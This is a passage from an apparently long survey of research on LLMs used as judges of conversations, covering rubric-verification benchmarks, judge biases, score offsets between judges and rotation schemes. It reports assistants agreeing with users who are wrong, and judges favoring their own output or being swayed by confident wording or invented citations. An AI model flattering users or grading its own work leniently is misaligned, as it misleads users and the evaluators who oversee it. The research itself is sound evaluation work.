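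The wording of the prompts may explain some of it. In the yes-or-no prompt that requires an explanation, the judge is asked whether the reply seems natural and human, which is not what the annotators rated, and this prompt has the lowest correlations in the table. None of the prompts covers style. The annotators also had to give a reply at most 3 out of 5 for content if it covered everything in the scriptwriter's version but added relevant detail. A judge asked only whether the same information was present could reasonably give such a reply a 5. But when Subasic and colleagues gave the judge the annotators' instructions, the content correlation was slightly lower, at 0.36 compared with 0.40.

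The paper doesn't name the judge model used in its main experiment. A side experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the judge. If the main experiment did too, its correlations are weak evidence about current judges.

The human ratings weren't very consistent either. Cohen's kappa between annotators averaged a low 0.33, and all five gave the same rating only about a quarter of the time. In one conversation, a user can't decide between internships. The scripted reply offers to help and asks what the options are, while the model's reply asks for the top options and the pros and cons of each. An annotator called the model's reply reasonable but gave it 1 out of 5 for content, meaning no overlap with the scripted reply. A judge that saw some overlap would lose credit even though its rating was defensible.

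The judge did better when the annotators agreed with each other. The table shows how often it gave the annotators' most common rating.

| Annotators who gave the same rating | Yes-or-no judge agreed | 1-to-5 judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 76% | 34% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% |
| 5 of 5 | 93% | 63% |

Some of this improvement is probably due to easy cases. The researchers included two kinds of controls: random replies, which are easy to recognize as mismatches, and light rewordings of the scriptwriter's text. The annotators agreed most about these controls.

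Disagreement between people can't be the whole explanation either, because embedding similarity reached 0.58 on the same content ratings. It had some advantage, since it gives a finely graded number while the judge could only choose from two or five answers. Even so, the human ratings evidently contained information that the judge missed.

Combining the scores helped, though less than the paper suggests. Subasic and colleagues report that the random forest improved on the best single score by 30 to 40%, but in their own results the content correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.63 (about 9%) and the style correlation from 0.41 to 0.61 (about 49%). The random forest also did poorly on two other sets of conversations, where its content correlation was only 0.23 and 0.32, while a simpler linear regression reached 0.50 and 0.58. All these combinations need a human reply to compare against, which evaluators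 rarely have for new conversations.

The four judge prompts' scores had correlations between 0 and 0.13 with the annotators' ratings of reasonableness, which are the ratings closest to what an evaluator usually wants to know. These correlations are very low, but the annotators found more than 80% of every model's replies reasonable, so there was little variation for a judge to predict.

### Checking rubric items in long records

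*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can decide if a long text meets a single rubric item. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 items about research reports and 843 about coding sessions. Each report is a single document, averaging about 7,100 tokens, so those results reveal little about conversations. The coding sessions are more relevant because they run to as many as 180 turns and include the assistant's messages, tool calls and their results. They average about 49,400 tokens, and many of their rubric items come from instructions that apply to the whole session.

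In one condensed example, the system prompt forbids the assistant to reveal secret keys or mention this rule. The user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses, citing the rule. The rubric item is whether the assistant avoided disclosing the system prompt. The judge passes the response because the assistant kept the key secret, even though citing the rule disclosed part of the system prompt.

Hired annotators and the researchers' own group labeled every item separately. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. Agreement was much higher than in UPHELD, partly because Peng and colleagues had first removed items that were ambiguous or a matter of taste.

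The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for four of the 18 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of research reports, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge of coding sessions.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research reports** | **94.7** | **91.4** | **91.7** | **85.6** |
| Format | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 91.9 |
| Numbers and dates | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 85.9 |
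| Logic | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 82.1 |
| Facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| **Coding sessions** | **86.5** | **89.4** | **85.0** | **72.3** |
| Requested task | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Planning | 83.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| Use of tools | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |
| System and project rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 69.8 |

Format was the easiest category in reports for most judges, since the evidence is visible on the page. Items about tools require the judge to match the assistant's actions with their results across the whole session, and GPT-OSS-20B scored only slightly above chance on them. But the scores for planning and tools are imprecise, because only 145 of the 843 coding items are fails. If the fails are spread evenly across categories, planning and tools have about 15 each, and missing one more would lower a judge's balanced accuracy in that category by about 3 points.

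Human annotators scored 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on coding sessions, close to the best LLM judges' scores. These figures average two groups that differed widely on coding sessions. The hired annotators scored 94.8, over 5 points above GPT-5.4, while the researchers' group scored only 86.2. The comparison also favors the human annotators because the final labels came from the same two groups, so a mistake that both groups made was counted as correct.

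Peng and colleagues read the judges' mistakes and found two common kinds: accepting partial evidence and adding a requirement that wasn't in the item. Judges could also replace the stated rule with a more familiar one. For example, one item required the assistant to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a session in English because the user had written in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly misjudged different items. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16% for reports and 21% for coding sessions.

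### Several items per prompt and several votes per item

Judging one item at a time means sending the judge the same long record once per item. Peng and colleagues tested whether one prompt could cover several items, using six judges and a fifth of the items. For research reports, the effects ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. For coding sessions, every judge lost accuracy when a prompt contained four or five items, often by more than 10 points. GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five items. The sample was small, but losses this large and consistent are good evidence for judging long conversations one item at a time, as HealthBench does.

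They also tested majority voting, in which the same judge grades an item several times and the most common verdict is used. Five votes changed scores by −0.1 to +4.3 points on coding sessions and by −0.1 to +1.1 points on reports. Further votes added little, and nine votes lowered GPT-OSS-120B's coding score by 3.6 points.

Voting helps only on items where the judge is usually right. If a judge is right with probability *p* each time, and its votes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is 78% for *p* = 0.7 but 22% for *p* = 0.3. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding items, and voting made errors on those items more likely.

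### Why the three tests give different impressions

Judges' scores differ between benchmarks mainly because the tasks differ. GPT-OSS-20B came last of 21 judges in RankJudge, yet its balanced accuracy on research reports in RuVerBench was 85.6%. A judge in RuVerBench receives a written requirement and answers yes or no, so guessing gives 50%. Guessing almost never succeeds in RankJudge, because the judge has to work out what went wrong and where. UPHELD's main ratings measure resemblance to one reply, so an equally good but different answer gets a low score.

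The reference labels differ too. RankJudge takes its labels from the plan for each conversation, and RuVerBench uses labels that people checked twice after unclear items were removed. UPHELD kept the replies its annotators disagreed about. Where all five annotators agreed, its yes-or-no judge matched them 93% of the time, which is close to the best results in RuVerBench. These figures are not strictly comparable, because UPHELD's is raw agreement on a set that includes trivial cases and RuVerBench's is balanced accuracy, but label quality probably explains much of the gap.

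The two tests also used different judges and settings. Claude Opus 4.7 was eleventh in RankJudge with its default thinking setting, but third of 18 on both reports and coding sessions in RuVerBench, where it ran at its maximum setting. Its RankJudge result is therefore less likely to reflect a fixed limit on its ability. Prompts also mattered more in RuVerBench. An instruction to pass an item only if the session fully and explicitly met it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding sessions by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so the advice to switch judges rather than adjust prompts doesn't always hold. Both tests used models from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

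Asking a judge whether the dip in the dinner conversation contains sesame is similar to a RuVerBench item, and a strong judge would probably get it right. Asking what is wrong with the conversation is closer to RankJudge, but harder, because the judge wouldn't know that there was exactly one flaw to find. None of the three papers reports how often judges find fault with a whole conversation that has no flaws.

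## Which biases sway an LLM judge, and what reduces them?

A judge is biased if its verdict changes because of something that should not matter, such as when it fails a plainly worded hummus recipe but passes the same recipe in a more confident tone. If it passes the recipe because it lacks the information that tahini contains sesame, that is an error of knowledge rather than a bias. Biases are a particular problem when comparing assistants, because a judge biased toward a confident tone will favor whichever assistant sounds most confident.

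### Changing one feature at a time

To measure a bias, researchers alter one feature of a reply, keep its quality the same, and count how often the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias this way in the MT-Bench paper, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items in front of the original ones. For example, a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred 21 of the 23 padded answers to the originals, while GPT-4 preferred only 2.

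Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, extended the approach to twelve biases. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of replies that people had compared. For seven of the biases, a language model rewrote both replies, removing the biasing feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model then checked that the better reply was still better. The final set has 4,504 pairs. A judge's score is the share of its originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change, so lower is better.

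The table gives this share in percent for five judges.

| What the worse reply gains | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 52.8 | 45.8 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Length | 66.0 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Citations of authorities | 28.2 | 12.9 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| Confident wording | 35.3 | 17.7 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| Agreement with the user | 39.7 | 26.9 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
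| All twelve biases | 35.2 | 22.2 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 10.2 |

Some of these changes are noise, since a judge's verdict on a close pair may change whatever the edit. Every edit should have pushed the judge toward the worse reply, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from wrong to right on 291 pairs. It went from right to wrong on 384, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%, with 1,087 pairs going from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right. The table therefore probably overstates how easily the stronger judges are misled. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier.

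### Position

Position bias affects pairwise comparison, where the verdict may depend on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each first-turn question in MT-Bench and showed them to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and favored the first answer in 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 24% and favored the first answer in 75%. Part of Claude-v1's bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, it favored the first answer in 11% of cases and the second in 29%. They suspected that position bias comes from the training data or from the models' left-to-right processing of text.

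Strong judges have improved since then, though it is hard to say by how much. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared ways of reducing bias in five judges from 2024 and 2025. It calls position bias negligible because the first position gained at most 4 percentage points in a test with two identical replies. That test would probably have found little bias in 2023 as well, since Zheng and colleagues reported that their judges always called identical answers a tie but had a strong position bias when the answers were merely similar. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares replies in spoken conversations of several turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the first position by 4.7%, while people showed almost no preference.

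The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts differ. In Soumik's tests on MT-Bench, this raised the judges' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points, but only the largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was clearly more than chance. On LLMBar, a set of pairs where the worse reply looks more appealing, agreement fell for all five judges, with the largest drop, 11.1 points, for GPT-4o.

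That drop makes the remedy look worse than it is. Every LLMBar pair has a better reply, so a tie always counts as wrong. If a judge picks a different reply in each order, one of its picks is correct, so a single run gets about half of these cases right by luck. Calling them ties removes those lucky correct answers. An evaluator who only needs averages can show each pair once in random order, which cancels the bias over many pairs and takes half as many judge calls.

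Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three example judgments to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but each call cost four times as much. They warned that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Length

Longer replies tend to score higher. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then had the same models rank the answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was 1.66 to 3.00 places.

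This correlation doesn't by itself show bias, because a longer reply may be better. It may mention a side effect that a shorter one leaves out, and completeness was one of the five criteria in this study. In *MTalk-Bench*, LLM judges favored longer replies by 17.3%, but people also favored them, by 12.9%. If the human preference reflects real quality, only the 4.4-point difference looks like bias.

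Soumik used two sets of reply pairs to separate the effect of length from that of quality. In 50 pairs, one reply was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one reply was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. A judge biased toward length would pick the longer reply in both sets, while a judge that responds to quality would pick it only in the second.

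All five judges picked the complete reply at least 88% of the time, but they differed in whether they favored padded ones. Soumik's bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator has to test a judge to know whether it has a length bias and in which direction.

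In *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), the judge did not consistently reward longer replies. The study tested 12 models as therapists in conversations with simulated patients. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each 20-message conversation as a whole, scoring five aspects from 1 to 6. The models wrote more than ten sentences per reply on average. When they were told to write fewer than four, the mean score across models rose, as did the worst model's score, but the best model's score fell.

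MindEval doesn't rule out a length bias, however. The models had to write different replies, not shorter versions of the same ones, so quality changed along with length. One of the five aspects also covers wordiness, so the judge had a reason to mark long replies down. Doing so was arguably right, since one of the psychologists who graded some of the conversations complained of having to reread long replies to understand them.

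Zhou and colleagues attribute the persistence of length bias to preferences that models pick up in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. No method in Soumik's comparison reduced length bias in every judge. Evaluators who care about brevity can make it a criterion, as MindEval does, or set a word limit and enforce it with a program.

### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference, a judge's undue favor for its own output, by comparing each LLM judge's choices with people's. GPT-4 chose its own answers 10% more often than people did, and Claude-v1 chose its own 25% more often. But both judges also favored some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the researchers drew no conclusion about whether LLM judges have this bias.

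A judge may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Ansari and colleagues controlled for this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Each of the eight models ranked all eight answers to a question without being told who wrote them. The researchers then subtracted the rank each model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Its published win rate implies that it gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 places was close to the maximum possible, because the other judges ranked its answers about 2nd. Qwen3.5 122B had a bias of 0.73 places, even though it placed its own answer above a competitor's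 only 30% of the time.

The bias was smaller in the simulated consultations. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the number of messages the judges saw varied from two to eight.

Labeling each answer with its author slightly reduced judges' average bias toward their own answers, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. The researchers think judges respond to a familiar style, format or way of reasoning, rather than favoring answers because they recognize them as their own. Removing the five criteria and asking only for an overall ranking also made little difference (1.26 places on 100 questions). The study shows that judges disagree with other judges about their own answers, but it doesn't show which side is right because the comparison with physicians is unfinished.

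Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges rubric items whose correct answers a program can determine, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They measured self-preference by dividing each judge's false pass rate on its own output by its false pass rate on the output of unrelated models. A ratio of 2 means that a judge is twice as likely to overlook a failure in its own output as in an unrelated model's.

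On code, most judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was right on 97% of these items, so its ratio compares two small error rates. On instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. Part of the result on code may arise because a model that misread a programming task when writing the code may misread it again when judging.

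Self-preference bias was much worse in pairwise comparison than with rubric items. Models from the same family also favored each other's output, so an evaluator who wants to avoid this bias should choose a judge from a different developer. Panels of several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Self-preference can also change rankings of conversations. When GPT-5 replaced Claude as the judge in MindEval, it ranked itself an average of 1.58 places higher, although Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself slightly lower than Claude had. In RankJudge, Tang and colleagues tested judges on planted flaws, and GPT-5.5 lost its advantage when another model wrote the conversations.

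### Confidence, citations and formatting

Unlike the MT-Bench paper, JudgeBiasBench tests the effect of tone. It gives judges a worse reply that uses words like "undoubtedly" or cites an authority. In one example, the reply cites an invented reference work as proof that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Zhou and colleagues argue that judges treat such features as signs of competence because the two often occur together.

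Citations overturned 28% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, but only 3 to 11% of those from the three strongest judges in the table. Confident wording overturned 35% and 6 to 12%, respectively. Specialized judges were no more resistant. Confident wording overturned 68% of the correct verdicts from Prometheus-7B, a small model trained for grading.

The effect may be weaker when a judge grades replies one at a time. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), six judges using a detailed rubric gave almost all the altered replies lower average scores than the originals. Some of the alterations were real faults, such as factual errors, so the judges were right to score those replies lower.

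Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Judges compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and lists. On the scale from −1 to 1, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, but their taste alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

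Asking the judge for a step-by-step analysis before its verdict lowered the preference to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Putting all replies into the same format before judging should work better, unless the user asked for a particular format.

### Agreement with the user

Assistants sometimes agree with a user who is wrong, as most did in the *MultiChallenge* conversation about setting up an e-reader, and a judge may reward them for it. In JudgeBiasBench, a user might claim that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, and the worse reply agrees. Agreement or flattery overturned 40% of the correct verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8 to 15% of those by the three strongest judges in the table.

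The cause may be how developers train assistants. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, cites an analysis by Shapira and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings makes assistants more agreeable if agreeable replies get higher ratings. The same models often serve as judges, but the analysis is about assistants, so the finding may not apply to judging.

A narrow rubric item should leave less room for this bias. Suppose the user in the dinner conversation adds that hummus is free of sesame, and the assistant agrees. A judge that rates helpfulness may give credit for the friendly confirmation, but the confirmation is irrelevant if the judge only checks whether the recipe contains sesame. JudgeBiasBench compares whole replies, so it doesn't show how much a narrow item would help.

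### Better prompts and special training

Some remedies target several biases at once. Soumik tested a prompt that asks for a step-by-step analysis and a combined method that adds a rubric with five criteria and runs the comparison in both orders. The table shows the percentage of each judge's verdicts that matched the human label.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain prompt | Analysis | Combined | LLMBar: plain prompt | Analysis | Combined |
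|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

Asking for an analysis never lowered agreement, though most of the gains were small. The combined method raised agreement for three judges on MT-Bench but lowered it for three on LLMBar, where ties again count as wrong. Asking for an analysis is therefore safer for a judge the evaluator hasn't tested. These figures measure overall agreement with people, which can rise for reasons other than less bias.

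Zhou and colleagues trained a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples in which the worse reply had a misleading feature. This reduced the share of correct verdicts that biases overturned from 26.9% to 10.8%. Similar training without these examples reduced it only to 20.7%.

But the trained judge may have overcorrected. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones, even though the alterations were meant to mislead it. In most altered pairs, the worse reply has the added feature, so the judge has probably learned to count that feature against a reply. It might therefore reject a good reply for citing a real source.

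### Earlier turns and the place of a flaw

Most of these tests used single replies, but a conversation could introduce other biases. For example, a judge that has just read two excellent replies might be more lenient with a bad third one. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Testing it would require keeping the third reply the same, varying the quality of the first two, and checking whether the verdict on the third changes.

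The closest evidence on whether a judge's earlier verdicts affect its later ones comes from a test of 12 models by Temkit. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a meal is healthy, either alone or after 5 to 50 similar questions and answers in the same chat. When 90% of the earlier answers were the same, the models were on average about 5 percentage points more likely to give that answer next. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, and a run of "no" had about 1.5 times the effect of a run of "yes". The effect was about twice as large for questions the model was unsure about. About 7% of the answers were unusable, and the effect nearly disappears under the least favorable assumption about them.

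Temkit's remedy is to start a new chat for every item. For a conversation, that means giving the judge the history each time without its verdicts on earlier replies. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that old scores can also remain in the prompt when a judge grades a revised reply.

A judge might also be more likely to overlook a flaw in the middle of a long transcript. Temkit cites earlier research in which models made better use of information at the beginning and end of a long text than in the middle. There is little direct evidence about this effect in judges either. Tang and colleagues knew which turn contained each flaw, but their conversations were short and their main results don't give accuracy by turn.

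Length seems to make flaws harder to find. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot errors in records of assistants using software tools. On the longest quarter of the records, accuracy at finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points, while accuracy at judging individual steps fell less, by 3.8 to 13.5 points. Longer records may also involve harder tasks, and these results don't show whether an early error is easier to find than a late one.

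If judges miss more mistakes in longer transcripts, more of an assistant's mistakes could go unnoticed when it takes more turns to finish a task. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so evaluators can't assume that rates measured on one assistant apply to another. The paper does not yet report results from its experiment on transcript length.

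### Which biases a program avoids

A program that counts words gives the same verdict regardless of who wrote the reply, how confident it sounds or whether it agrees with the user. It also checks each reply separately, so position has no effect. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even on rubric items that a program can check, and using a program for those items removes it. Length can still affect some checks, such as a search for required words, which a long reply is more likely to pass.

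The verdicts left to an LLM judge, such as whether a dinner invitation sounds friendly, can still be biased by a reply's length, formatting, tone or agreement with the user, and by the judge's preference for its own writing. If the judge compares two replies, their order can also affect the verdict.

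## How much does a score depend on which judge gave it?

Two judges can rank assistants in the same order and still give them very different scores. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and then each grade all the replies from 1 to 10. Each row of the table is a graded model and each column is a judge.

| Graded model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Panel average |
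|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

Claude's replies score 7.91 when GPT-5.2 grades them and 9.62 when Gemini does. That 1.71-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the last column.

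### The judge offset

A judge's offset is how far its score is above (more lenient) or below (stricter) the average score from a panel of judges. The panel's average for Claude's replies was 8.61, with an offset of about +1.0 for Gemini and −0.7 for GPT-5.2. By definition, the panel's offsets add up to zero.

Grading 8,000 conversations instead of 80 wouldn't reduce a judge's offset. Random errors partly cancel in an average, but a judge that adds a point to every conversation's score also adds a point to the average. The usual confidence interval doesn't include this offset, because it reflects only how much the scores vary from question to question. It is about ±0.13 for GPT-5.2's score of 7.91 and ±0.12 for Gemini's 9.62.

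A judge's offset varies with the benchmark and with the model whose replies it is grading, so an evaluator can't look up one fixed value. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, the benchmark of simulated therapy conversations. GPT-5.2 scored Qwen's replies 1.04 points below the panel average and Claude's 0.71 points below it.

### Where the variance comes from

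Variance measures how much a result would change if someone repeated the evaluation. It is the average squared distance from the mean. Zhu and colleagues split the variance of a model's final score into four parts. Suppose the model answers *n* questions *m* times each, and *K* judges from a panel of *P* grade every reply. Then

variance = *C*/*n* + *G*/(*nm*) + *R*/(*nmK*) + (*J*/*K*) × (*P* − *K*)/(*P* − 1)

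*C* is the conversation variance, which is large if the model does much better on some questions than on others. *G* is the generation variance, which measures how much attempts at the same question differ. *J* is the judge variance, the average of the squared offsets. *R*, the residual, covers everything else, such as a judge that is strict about code but lenient about poetry.

The first three terms have *n* in the denominator, so adding questions reduces them. The judge term contains only the number of judges, and it disappears when the evaluator uses the whole panel (*K* = *P*) because the offsets then cancel.

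Here are the figures for Claude on MT-Bench, with 80 questions, one reply to each and one judge from the panel of five.

| Source | Variance of a single score | Divided by | Part of the final variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.393 | 80 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Generation | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| Residual | 0.830 | 80 | 0.010 | 2% |
| Judge | 0.427 | 1 | 0.427 | 97% |

The residual is the largest source of variance in a single score, but averaging over 80 questions nearly eliminates it. With 800 questions instead of 80, the total variance would fall only from 0.442 to 0.429, and the typical error (its square root) from 0.67 points to 0.65. The zero for generation means the difference between attempts was too small to detect.

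The 97% figure applies when the evaluator picks the judge at random. Evaluators usually choose one judge and keep it, so their scores look stable from one run to the next. That judge's offset becomes visible only when someone compares those scores with another judge's.

### When an offset changes the ranking

The 97% overstates the problem for anyone who only wants to know which assistant is better, because an offset changes a ranking only if it differs between assistants. On MT-Bench, the offset differed enough to change the winner. Even after grading ten replies to every question, Llama ranked Claude first and GPT-5.2 ranked itself first, while the other three judges ranked Gemini first, as the panel did. Qwen's scores barely differed between models, ranging from 7.87 to 8.02 in the table, and it tied itself for first place although the panel ranked it last.

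Even the panel average doesn't always show which model is better, because it keeps some self-preference when the models under test are on the panel. GPT-5.2 leads Claude by 0.11 points in the last column, but only because its own grades put it 0.76 points ahead. Without either model's grades, the remaining three judges put Claude ahead by 0.07.

Rankings can be much more stable than this. Ye and colleagues had three judges grade the same replies in Hy-MultiTurn, using yes-or-no rubric items. A model's score varied between judges by 4.9 points out of 100 on average, and by 8.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, yet the judges ranked the models almost identically (Spearman correlation of at least 0.98). *ComplexIF* (2026) found the same pattern with three judges. The narrow rubric items may have helped, but the Hy-MultiTurn scores also ranged from 39 to 77, so a 5-point shift rarely changed the models' order.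 The choice of judge could still change the order of two models with similar scores. Qwen 3.6 put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of Opus 4.7 by 3.8 points, while GPT-5.2 put it behind by 1.2.

### One judge, random judges, all judges or rotation

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of using several judges, each with five judge calls per question. They treated the full panel's ranking as correct, drew 5,000 random samples of the data for each method, and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the panel's.

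| Method | Replies per question | Variance, apart from the conversation term | Value for Claude | Top model changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge grades everything | 5 | *J* + (*G* + *R*)/400 | 0.429 | 51% |
| A random judge for each reply | 5 | (*G* + *J* + *R*)/400 | 0.0031 | 33% |
| All five judges grade the same reply | 1 | (5*G* + *R*)/400 | 0.0021 | 27% |
| Judges take turns | 5 | (*G* + *R*)/400 | 0.0021 | 20% |

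The 400 calls are five for each of 80 questions. Assigning judges at random helps a lot because it turns their offsets into random errors, which shrink with more calls. But chance may give one judge more replies than another, so some of the offset remains. Having all five judges score the same reply cancels the offsets exactly, though it covers only one reply per question. This is no disadvantage for Claude, whose replies to a question hardly varied in quality. Llama's replies varied more, and for Llama, assigning judges at random gave a lower variance than having all five score one reply.

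Rotation, which Zhu and colleagues call CyclicJudge, has every judge grade the same number of replies, so the offsets cancel. Each reply gets only one grade, so rotation needs no more calls than a single judge does. An evaluator limited to one call per question can shuffle the 80 questions and give 16 to each of the five judges. Without shuffling, one judge might get most of the math questions in an ordered list.

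The figures in the last column are high partly because Gemini led GPT-5.2 by only 0.03 points. A small error could change the winner, though few people would care which of the two came first. On MindEval, where Claude led by 0.5 points on a 5-point scale, a single judge changed the winner 20% of the time and the other methods never did. More calls helped every method except the single judge. With 50 calls per question on MT-Bench, rotation changed the winner 0.2% of the time, while a single judge did about half the time.

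But Zhu and colleagues count only judge calls and treat them as equally expensive. Prices differ between judges, and rotation needs five replies per question where the all-judges method needs one. For a long conversation with a simulated user, producing the conversation may cost more than grading it. Having all five judges grade one conversation could then be the better choice, especially on a benchmark like MindEval, where the generation variance was small. Rotation also corrects only the average score. Each conversation's score still includes its judge's offset, so these scores are unreliable for picking out the worst conversations.

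### Errors that all the judges share

A judge's offset is measured against the panel average, so changing how judges are assigned cannot remove an error that the whole panel makes. If all five judges overlooked that tahini contains sesame, each would pass the hummus recipe and their offsets on that question would be zero. If all five gave long replies an extra half point, the panel average for those replies would rise by half a point and the offsets would stay the same.

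Shared errors seem to be common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with an average error correlation *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

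*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

which is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous they were right 91% of the time, far less often than nine independent judges would be. Some of these items were ambiguous enough to divide people too, and none was a conversation. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that compare replies, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones.

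Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from shared biases statistically, without human labels. Their method finds patterns in how the judges' scores rise and fall together. It treats the strongest pattern as quality and weaker ones as biases, such as a preference for long text. On six datasets with numerical ratings, its error was 17% lower on average than that of a simple mean of the judges' scores. If length influenced the judges more than quality did, however, the method would treat length as quality. The researchers suggest checking against a small set of human ratings in such cases.

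### MTDEval, one evaluator trained on five judges

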